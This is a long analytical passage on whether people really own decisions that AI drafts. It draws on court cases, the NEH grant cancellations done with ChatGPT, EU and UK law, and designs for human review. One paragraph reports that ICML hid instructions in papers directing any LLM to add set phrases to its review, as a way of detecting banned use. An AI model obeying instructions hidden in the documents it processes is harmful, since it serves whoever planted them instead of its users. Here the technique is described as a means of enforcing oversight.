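Australian judges have been more willing than American ones to infer from the circumstances that a minister did not think about a case. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), two men challenged the minister's decision to cancel their visas in the national interest. The Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether the minister had engaged in an "active intellectual process" before cancelling them.

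The judges based their answer largely on the timing, in a passage that Crikey quotes. The minister received Mr Carrascalao's papers at 7:42 one evening and the other man's at 7:48. He finished the other man's case at 8:18 and cancelled Mr Carrascalao's visa at 8:25. If he took the cases one at a time, he had at most 13 minutes for Mr Carrascalao's. The court found that even the full 43 minutes was too short for both cases.

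Donnelly (2018) agrees that the minister failed to give the cases proper thought overall, but finds it paradoxical that the judges also made some effort to show that he had thought actively about part of the justification. This shows how hard it is to judge a mental process from outside, since a person may think carefully about one question and ignore the rest.

Later judges did not turn the ruling into a minimum reading time. In a challenge the Federal Court of Australia heard in 2019, a man called Chetcuti argued that the minister had spent no more than 11 minutes on his case. In a later case in the same court, the minister had taken roughly an hour to decide, and the judge dismissed the challenge although the written reasons contained several errors.

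AI summaries will make the time a minister spends on a decision less useful as evidence. Forty-three minutes is too short to read two thick files but more than enough to read two six-page summaries. If a minister reads a summary carefully, a court will learn little from how long she took and will have to compare the summary with the file, as the High Court did in Peko-Wallsend. Timing would still be useful evidence in extreme cases. A minister who cancelled visas as fast as Cigna's doctors reportedly denied claims would have trouble persuading an Australian judge that she had considered any of the cases.

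### A letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter saying that the office would accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. Pintarich used the letter to get a bank loan and paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed most of the interest.

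The official had not read the letter before it went out. He said he had only meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax, and that the sentence about interest shouldn't have been there. He also wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel such a large sum.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges accepted that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, because they held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter met the second requirement, but nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel the interest.

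Justice Kerr disagreed. The official had the authority to decide, the case was his, and he had deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr saw no difference between this and an official dictating a letter, getting it back with a mistake, and signing it without checking. Citizens and banks need to be able to rely on what looks like a decision. He added that the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

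The majority called the circumstances quite unusual and unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this in 2018, and generative AI has added reason for doubt, because officials can now produce fluent letters on any subject without reading them. The ruling is narrower than it first seems, because the majority allowed that their general description of a decision may not fit every legal question, and some Australian statutes expressly treat a computer's output as an agency's decision. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that it would be unfair to let the office go back on it, but he raised these points too late for the court to consider. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

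The case is a problem for anyone who wants the law to require human thought, because the majority did require it, and this benefited the organisation that had failed to provide it. If a hospital's system wrote to a patient offering free transport to the next hospital and no one had considered the offer, the same reasoning might let the hospital withdraw it. Kerr's approach would hold the hospital to its offer, giving staff a stronger reason to read letters before sending them.

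### Reasons given at the time

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court limited an agency's ability to defend a decision in court with new reasons. The managers of a utility holding company had bought shares in it while it was being reorganised. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other owners. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established about people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that the earlier cases established no such principle. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court held that it could judge the order only on the grounds on which the Commission had acted.

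The Commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result relying on its own experience of reorganisations, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. An agency can therefore keep its decision if it makes the decision again for a valid reason, but its lawyers can't supply the reason in court.

The Chenery rule partly answers the experiments on choice blindness, because it holds an agency to what it wrote at the time. But the rule is more about what the agency wrote than what its members thought. If the clinic's board published an AI-drafted statement on the night of the vote, a court applying the rule would start from that statement, even if no member had thought about anything in it.

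Judges sometimes check whether the written reasons for a decision were the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court sent the decision to add a citizenship question to the census back to the department because the stated reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. Such cases are rare, and the challengers needed unusually good evidence of what had really happened.

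### Cancelling grants with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to writers, scholars and institutions. By statute, the NEH's chairperson has the final say on awards. In the lawsuit that followed, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) found that two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the President's office, had chosen which grants to cancel.

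One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had changed city building codes and for discussions about the service of Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a project in which veterans in West Texas would read books about war.

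Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to pick grants for cancellation. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list without learning that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He objected that some of the explanations showed no connection with DEI and asked DOGE not to cancel those grants, but added that it was "your decision". The two men rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

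In the economists' terms, McDonald had formal authority but very little real authority. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, held that DOGE had no legal power to make these decisions and that McDonald's name on the letters did not give it that power. She also held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She wrote that the government could not treat ChatGPT as an independent actor. An AI system's classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them as part of an official action.

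That makes the government liable for the classifications, but it doesn't show that anyone understood them when the letters went out. Fox later defended some of them. Asked under oath about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in 1873, he agreed with ChatGPT that the film was DEI because it focused on a single race. His answer helped to prove that the government had classified grants by race, but it can't establish what he thought when he pasted the explanation into a spreadsheet.

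The case also shows how an organisation can give several different reasons for the same decisions. The spreadsheet gave ChatGPT's reasons. One version of the letters said that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had made such findings about individual recipients. In court, government lawyers cited rewarding merit and reducing waste, but McMahon found no evidence that merit had played any meaningful role. The 27 documents that the government first produced as its complete record showed none of this and did not mention ChatGPT. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which turned up about 3,700 more.

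She did not rule that reasons drafted by a chatbot are unlawful in themselves. The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the general statute on agency decisions. That claim would have tested the quality of the reasoning more directly, but she left it undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it. If McDonald had read, considered and approved the list himself, the government would have had a much better answer to the complaint about authority, but it would still have had to defend cancelling grants because of the race or sex of the people they concerned.

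Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the government to rescind the letters but not to pay the money immediately. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the NEH has begun to restore the grants. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

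### Judges who signed without checking

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not exist. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research and a law clerk in Wingate's had used the AI tool Perplexity for drafting. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

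In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because the order relied on cases that did not exist. The winning side's lawyer had apparently written it, and the trial judge had signed it. American judges often sign orders that lawyers have drafted for them, as they did long before AI, and they assume that the lawyer has at least read the cases.

In all three episodes the legal remedy was to withdraw or cancel the ruling. This corrects the document, and a judge can then reach the same result in a sound ruling. The remedy is a weaker safeguard when a draft's citations are all genuine but the judge never examined its reasoning, because the losing side would find no evidence of that failure.

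### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

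In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

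The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, so the lender's formal right to decide otherwise counted for little. But the Court of Justice set no percentage, and many forms of influence would probably fall short of its test. For example, the discriminatory system in the Joint Research Centre's experiment influenced professionals who often rejected its advice, so a court might well find that they hadn't drawn strongly on it.

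In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. The company that ran the assessment could ask a court or regulator to weigh its trade secrets against her rights, but it couldn't simply refuse to explain.

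None of these rules would help the nurse with the closure, because Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals. The article could help a night caller if the hospital's software gave her a morning appointment when she needed an ambulance.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR, allowing organisations to make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such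 as health data.

The Act leaves regulators to explain much of what "meaningful" means. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, had already described what it expected in guidance on AI written under the earlier law. Reviewers should be actively involved, not just make a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all available input data, and take account of other relevant factors.

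This requires more than a power to override. Walton's recruiter would probably not satisfy the regulator unless she looked at the applications. If she read each one carefully, she might pass without ever asking whether "high performer" was the right thing to predict. Most data protection guidance on human review concerns the individual case, and the evaluative frame can go unnoticed because it is the same in every case.

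An organisation can also accept that a decision is automated and provide the safeguards, so that it need not pretend an employee considered each case. For the repeat-prescription notes or the night calls, that may be more honest than having a reviewer who approves everything.

### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or sort emergency calls. Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

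Organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

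Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are *able* to do, which is the capacity view that Walton criticised. A hospital could buy a system that meets every design requirement, train the nurse who oversees it, and still find that she approves its advice without checking it. The Act's drafters had a practical reason to focus on ability, since a manufacturer can control what the nurse sees on the screen but can't make her think about it.

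Software that sorts the hospital's night callers would probably be high-risk, because the Act lists systems for emergency calls and for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A system that summarises 900 pages for a board considering a closure probably wouldn't be, even though its output might affect more people.

### Directors and their papers

If the hospital were a company, its directors would also owe it a duty of care, and two cases show how that duty applies to board papers. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The price was far above the market price, but the directors hadn't asked for a study of the company's value, and the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested the figure himself. He explained the deal in a 20-minute talk, without a written summary. Neither he nor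 the directors had read the merger agreement.

Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. Delaware courts normally defer to a board's business judgment, but only if the directors have informed themselves first. State law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers. The court refused to count Van Gorkom's talk as such a report because he knew too little about what he was presenting.

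The ruling alarmed directors. In 1986 Delaware let companies adopt a rule freeing their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and most large companies did. Directors there still have a duty to inform themselves, but shareholders can seldom make them pay for breaching it.

In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian judge ruled that directors must read and understand the accounts they approve, and cannot delegate that task. The directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They were experienced and honest, and had relied on their finance staff and a leading firm of auditors. Justice Middleton accepted that directors may delegate a great deal, but held that these directors knew about the loans and should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the mistake. When they complained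 of having too much to read, he replied that a board can control how much information it receives.

That reply could support either side of the argument about AI-prepared papers. A board that finds 900 pages too much may ask for a six-page summary, which software could produce. But Healey also suggests that a summary can't replace a document that directors have a personal duty to approve. A director who asked a chatbot to summarise the accounts and missed the debt would be in a worse position than Centro's directors, who had auditors to rely on.

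It is unsettled whether directors may rely on a paper prepared by AI as they may rely on one prepared by a finance director. Delaware's statute protects reliance on company records and on information from officers, employees, committees and outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. The Australian provision lists employees, professional advisers, other directors and committees, and requires directors to assess the information independently. Neither list mentions software, so a strict reading could leave directors who rely on an AI summary unprotected.

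In practice, somebody usually presents the paper to the board. If an analyst has compared the summary with the records and tells the directors that it is fair, they are relying on her, as they would if she had used a spreadsheet. If she forwards it unread, she resembles Van Gorkom describing an agreement he hadn't read, and a court could refuse to treat her paper as a report worth relying on. This reading fits both statutes and puts the duty on a person who can carry it out.

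### Which parts of ownership the law requires

The law most strongly requires that the person who decides have access to the grounds of the decision, though mainly to facts that a statute makes relevant. She may work from a summary, but she takes the risk of whatever it leaves out. The rules on understanding are less consistent. An Australian minister must think actively about a visa and an Australian director must understand the accounts, while an American official who signs a plausible document will usually not be questioned about what she was thinking.

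Courts rarely require decision-makers to agree with the reasons given for a decision. A board member who thinks cost per patient is a poor measure, but votes for closure to please the chair, has probably made a valid decision, provided that the board has the power to decide and the published reasons are not a pretence. She does not have to be able to defend those reasons either. Under the Chenery rule, a public body must stand by the reasons it gave, but its lawyers defend them. A person affected by an automated decision can sometimes insist that a human reconsider it. This is closer to what the nurse wants, but she has no such right over the closure of a clinic.

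General rules about decision-making cover the evaluative frame least, although particular laws supply parts of it. Congress had told the NEH to support work on the culture of minorities, so officials who treated that subject as a reason for cancellation applied a frame that contradicted the statute. Anti-discrimination law likewise rules out some definitions of a good job applicant. But the law often won't determine whether cost per patient matters more than the length of a parent's journey. The hospital could then let a system choose between them by default, and the closure might survive every legal challenge even though nobody had decided that cost mattered more.

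## Organisational designs that keep authorisation separate

If the hospital wants its board to choose between cost and travel, it has to require this in its own procedures, because the law probably won't. Several designs could help, but they serve different purposes, and organisations often add a human approval step without deciding what it is for.

### What the approval is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person in an automated process might play. The person may correct the system's errors, take over when it fails, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or carry the legal responsibility. They may also slow the process down, link the system to its users, or keep a job that would otherwise disappear. The ninth role is to serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks, and Crootof and colleagues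 suspect that many reviewers now do little else.

Correcting errors and justifying decisions are easy to confuse. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It accused people of cheating, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many never checked, and started taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers seem to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed, but a process that gets 44% of its accusations wrong is still terrible.

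A reviewer who corrects errors needs the facts of each case and enough time to compare them with the output. An organisation can measure her success by counting the errors she catches, and could replace her with a second machine that catches more. A person who justifies a decision needs to know the criteria and why they are reasonable, and counting errors won't show whether she does. Crootof and colleagues warn that unless she understands the basis of the recommendation, her explanation is only a rationalisation after the event, though it may still make the decision look more legitimate.

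The hospital's board is there mainly to justify. Its members won't recount the attendance records, so somebody else has to correct them.

### Fixing the criteria first

Before anyone runs the AI system, the authoriser writes down the goals, the criteria, any thresholds and the options to compare. Whoever operates the system copies these into its instructions. The authoriser can change them later but must record each change and the reason. This would stop a chief executive from trying one criterion after another until closure ranked first, and the system from supplying a criterion that nobody chose.

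An experiment supports this design, though it did not involve AI. In 2005 Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other well educated, and people tended to give more weight to whichever strength the man had. When they had to rate the importance of the criteria before learning which applicant was which, the preference for the man disappeared.

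The drawback is that the board has to choose its criteria when it knows least. If it could never revise them, it would lose the reasons its members form while reading the evidence.

American regulators have long argued about a similar separation. In 1983 the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* recommended that agencies distinguish risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous something is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. This was meant to keep political preferences from distorting the estimates, but the report did not recommend moving the two tasks into separate organisations. It also acknowledged that assessors have to make policy choices whenever the science leaves a gap.

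Later reports from the same body criticised the way the separation had worked. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that a technically sound assessment can answer the wrong question, and that officials and affected people should help frame the problem from the start. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the distinction but added an opening stage in which managers and assessors agree on the options and what they need to know. The hospital could copy this by having the board and the analyst settle the criteria together, while the board still makes the value choices.

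### A decision file

A decision file puts evidence, inference, value choices and dissent under separate headings, and records who or what produced each entry. The attendance figures and their sources go under evidence. The step from "six patients a night" to "probably no serious harm" goes under inference. The judgment that eleven more minutes of travel is acceptable goes under value choices, and the head nurse's objection goes under dissent in her own words. This guards against caveats being lost and value judgments being mistaken for facts.

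Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a stricter record that lists the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the degree of confidence and a *falsifier*, which is whatever would lead someone to revise the recommendation. For the clinic, the falsifier might be the bus company withdrawing its evening service. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the proposal contained, so an outsider can't tell a decision with no stated or recoverable falsifier from a rubber stamp.

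He illustrates the problem with criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box recommending some low-risk offenders for an alternative to prison. Judges had to explain sentences outside the state's guidelines, but they didn't have to explain following or ignoring the recommendation, because both counted as complying. Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Nobody could inspect the judges' reasons in individual cases, because the rules did not require judges to record them. Lumbroso accepts that requiring reasons might not have reduced the difference.

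He also proposes a check on whether a record is accurate. Someone who took no part in the work reads only the record and predicts whether a particular change, such as the loss of the evening bus, would reverse the recommendation. The organisation then gives the same AI system the original instructions twice, once with the change and once without, and compares the results with the prediction. If the system recommends closure with or without the bus, the travel argument in its draft may not have affected the recommendation. This tests what the system's recommendation depends on, but the hospital can't rerun its board's decision in the same way.

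The evidence so far consists of Lumbroso's own projects, which he calls illustrations. In one, a draft record for a public software tool recommended changing a setting. A collaborator checked the code and found that the setting had had the recommended value since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation but left the mistake in the record. Auditors have used a similar standard for years. American rules require working papers that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could follow from the evidence to the conclusions.

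### Writing reasons before seeing the machine's

Each authoriser can record a provisional view and the main reasons for it before opening the AI summary. A secretary collects these notes, releases the summary, and asks everyone to note any changes to their view and the reasons for them. Experiments on cognitive forcing support this order, but people who commit first may also resist good advice.

Board members need something to base their first view on, and the summary is usually all they get. The hospital could give each member a different set of twenty letters from patients and doctors. Reading them would take perhaps an hour, and together the members would see far more of the consultation than any one of them could alone.

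### Judgment ownership checkpoints

Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgments that a person must own and place a *judgment ownership checkpoint* at each. At each checkpoint, someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. Nobody has to record every instruction to the machine. In peer review, the checkpoints might cover a paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation.

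The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried a related approach in 2026. Under its conservative policy, reviewers couldn't use large language models (LLMs) at all. Under its permissive policy, they could use one to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. In one example from the ICML policy, reviewers form their overall judgment and three main reasons for it without the LLM, then return to the LLM only for polishing. This boundary is similar to Ye's checkpoints, but the policy restricts how reviewers use an LLM and doesn't test whether they can defend the result.

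Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compared the policies by randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to one or the other. The policy made almost no difference to scores, reviewers' confidence or decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer. Software for detecting AI text classified 52.2% of reviews under the conservative policy as written by humans, compared with 37.0% under the permissive one. Such software makes mistakes, but in an anonymous survey 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, admitted using one, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a use that it prohibited. Many blamed their workload or said they didn't know what was allowed.

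The trial is good evidence that these two rules led to similar decisions. It can't show whether checkpoints work, because neither group had any. Among surveyed reviewers who had used an LLM, 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Asked whether the LLM had changed their sense of ownership, 68.6% reported no change, 20.3% an increase and 11.1% a decrease. These answers were easy to give, and only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 people replied. Some respondents also took ownership to mean that the analysis had to originate with the reviewer, while others thought it was enough that she could defend every claim.

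Peer review already lets authors challenge their reviewers by replying to them. But 15.3% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM to understand, evaluate or answer those replies, so LLMs may have handled part of this step too.

ICML enforced its ban by hiding instructions in each paper that told any LLM to include two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method exposed 795 reviews by 506 people. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of those reviews. Ye objects that detecting LLM use reveals little about whether the reviewer could have defended the review. That is true, but the reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs, and some authors had insisted on this condition, so breaking the agreement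 was wrong however good the reviews were.

Checking ownership directly would take much more work. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, so the conference had roughly 80,000. Asking reviewers to explain one criticism from each review, at ten minutes per review, would take more than 13,000 hours. A conference could question a random sample instead, and tell reviewers in advance that it would.

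Engineers have had a similar rule for decades. In most American states, a licensed engineer may seal plans only if she prepared them or had *responsible charge* of the work, which means direct control and personal supervision. A state board can take away her licence if she only stamps other people's drawings. In 1981, two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator's drawings had replaced each long hanging rod with two shorter ones, which doubled the load on a connection. The structural engineers' firm had stamped those drawings as reviewed without calculating the effect, and two of its engineers lost their Missouri licences. Responsible charge is backed by a penalty, unlike Ye's proposal, but the risk of losing a licence did not lead anyone to do the calculation.

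Research on auditors gives mixed support for personal sign-off. Carcello and Li (2013) found that audit quality and fees both rose after the UK began requiring the partner in charge to sign in their own name. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of improvement after US rules required firms to disclose the partner's name.

### An independent challenger

A challenger examines the case for a proposal and writes the best case against it. She shouldn't have helped prepare the proposal, and she should report to the board, not to the executive who wants it approved. She gets the original sources and a few days to read them, and whoever prepared the proposal must answer her objections in the decision file.

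Adding people does not by itself make a check independent. Banks use *dual control*, under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. In 2020 Citibank required three people to approve a transfer on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. All three misunderstood the same settings in the payment software, and the bank sent lenders nearly $900 million instead of the roughly $8 million in interest it meant to pay.

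Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if two situations leave exactly the same record, nobody can reliably tell them apart from that record alone. A six-page summary, for example, might omit the weekend-only proposal because the system dropped it or because nobody made it. The summary would be identical in both cases, so having more people read it carefully would not show which had happened. A challenger could find out by reading the original consultation replies.

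Having several AI systems argue with each other may not be a good substitute for human authorisation. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, cites a study by Gu and colleagues that tested six such arrangements on 3,600 medical cases. The systems suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24–38% of cases, and sometimes lost important evidence when they combined their answers.

Human challengers work better when they believe their own objections. In experiments that Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups came up with more and better solutions after hearing from a real dissenter than from someone told to play devil's advocate. The hospital should therefore choose the head nurse if she really doubts the closure. The role would take her away from some of her other work, and she might lose friends among the managers.

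### Permissions that stop the system from committing

The hospital can give the AI system permission to read files and write drafts but not to send letters, change rosters or pay anyone. A separate account does those things, and only after the authoriser has approved the exact version that will go out. This would have stopped the Australian tax office from sending its unread letter, provided the official's approval covered the letter's text and not just the details he typed into the template.

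Seck distinguishes a system whose output a human can override from one that cannot act until a human has approved. His design assigns each case to one of four levels. At the two lower levels the system completes the case, with later spot checks at one of them. At the two higher levels it waits for a person. He tested the system on 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment. It decided 10 correctly and sent the one it got wrong to a human. Two standard ways of prompting an AI system decided six and five correctly and gave no warning of their mistakes.

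Seck designed both the system and the test, and 11 cases is a very small sample. The 95% interval for 10 out of 11 runs from about 59% to nearly 100%, and the interval for 6 out of 11 runs from about 23% to 83%, so they overlap a good deal. A system can also avoid unnoticed errors by sending almost everything to a person, so a buyer should ask how many sound cases it held up.

For long tasks, somebody must decide how often the system should stop for a check. Li and colleagues assume that each step has at least a probability *p* of being right if the earlier steps were right. A run of *L* steps is then entirely right with probability at least *p*ᴸ. To keep *p*ᴸ at or above a target τ, the system can take at most ln τ / ln *p* steps between checks, rounded down. If *p* is 0.95 and the target is 50%, it can take 13 steps. A hospital would probably want a higher target, and at 90% the system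 could take only two. The formula is proven, but it is useful only if the hospital has measured *p* for the task. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any action that people can't undo.

Permissions reliably prevent a machine from committing the hospital to a decision by itself, but they can't make the person who clicks "approve" think about it, or stop a manager from telling the night staff before the vote to look for other jobs.

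### Planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by mixing flawed proposals in with the real ones, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing any they miss before anyone acts on them. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

If planted errors are much more common than real ones, the test will make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. In laboratory searches that Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A poor result also doesn't prove that AI caused it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at an earlier machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

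The method suits routine files better than board papers. Directors who approved a fake closure might feel cheated, and they make too few decisions for the count to mean much. The hospital could instead plant errors in the copy of the summary that its analyst checks.

### Comparing the reasons with what happened

When a decision is made, the organisation can set a date for someone who took no part in it to review the written reasons. The reviewer should first judge the reasons without knowing the outcome, because in experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988) people rated the same medical decision as worse when they knew it had turned out badly. She then checks whether the forecasts were right and whether anything listed as a falsifier has occurred, to catch reasons that nobody revised after they stopped being true.

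Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, suggests a harsher review in which a senior leader must defend a major decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without preparation or documents. Shabad argues that a complete audit trail can record everything a system did without showing that anyone understood it. His main example is Danske Bank, whose directors could not answer the Danish regulator's questions during a money-laundering scandal.

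But the regulator had also found that the bank documented its decisions poorly, which is a reason to keep better files. Memory is unreliable after three years, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that a confident leader might be defending reasons she never had. It would be fairer to let her read the file first and then question her about it. Shabad's article is an opinion piece, and neither version of the test has been trialled.

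### The night clinic, from start to finish

The hospital could combine these designs as follows.

| When | What people do | What goes into the file |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | The board meets the analyst and the head nurse, then sets its criteria: at least a 90% chance of no serious harm, separate figures for families without cars, and a comparison of every option that ten or more consultation replies propose | The criteria, and the names of members who disagreed |
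| Mid-February | Staff run the AI system, which can read the 900 pages and write drafts but can't send anything | The instructions, the draft and a source for each figure |
| Late February | The analyst checks the figures against the records. The head nurse, as challenger, reads 60 of the 800 replies, picked at random | The analyst's signed corrections, the nurse's objections and the answers to them |
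| Early March | Each member reads twenty letters, writes down a provisional view and then opens the summary | The first views, and what changed them |
| Mid-March | The members state their reasons and vote. The chair releases the approved letters to staff and patients | The votes, the reasons and the falsifiers |
| The following February | A reviewer from another hospital compares the reasons with events | Her findings, and the board's reply |

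Suppose 40 of the 800 replies asked the hospital to open the clinic only at weekends, and the AI system overlooked them. A random sample of 60 replies has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The head nurse finds three and searches for the rest, and the analyst has the system compare this option with the others. After her corrections, the file puts the chance of no serious harm at 80% for full closure and 93% for opening only at weekends.

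Full closure fails the test the board set in February. After arguing about whether the analyst has good enough grounds for the 93%, the members vote to open at weekends only. In June the night nurse asks what a parent without a car should do on a Tuesday. A member can tell her how much longer the parent's journey takes, why the board accepted that, and that the board will reconsider if the evening bus stops running. The file also shows that the member was worried about the bus before reading the summary.

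All this takes about 62 hours if the analyst spends three days on it, the head nurse two, and each of nine members three extra hours. The analyst would have needed three weeks, or about 105 hours, to write the briefing herself, so these steps use more than half of the time the AI system saved. That seems reasonable for a decision affecting thousands of people. Nobody has tested the whole combination. A hospital with less time should probably keep the criteria meeting and the challenger.

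### Two hundred files a day

A health authority could not do this for routine cases. Suppose it receives 200 applications a day for help with the cost of travelling to hospital. An AI system prepares each file and recommends a decision, and an official has to approve it. If a proper review takes eight minutes, the authority needs 26 hours and 40 minutes of review a day, or 3.8 reviewers working seven hours each.

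If it employs only two reviewers, they have 4.2 minutes for each file, regardless of the written procedure. Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer may legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. These two reviewers would not have enough time, even if they met the other conditions.

If the authority employs four reviewers, they have 80 minutes a day to spare, exactly enough for ten planted files. After two days they have seen 20 planted errors and caught 12, or 60%. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the reviewers might be missing anywhere from a fifth to nearly two thirds of such errors. If the system gets 5% of real files wrong, it makes ten mistakes a day, and between two and six of them will probably get through.

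After 20 working days the reviewers will have seen 200 planted errors. If they still catch 60%, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, and the authority can be confident that its reviewers miss at least three in ten. It can't rank individual reviewers after the first two days, because each will have seen only about five planted errors, and the difference between catching two and catching four could easily be luck.

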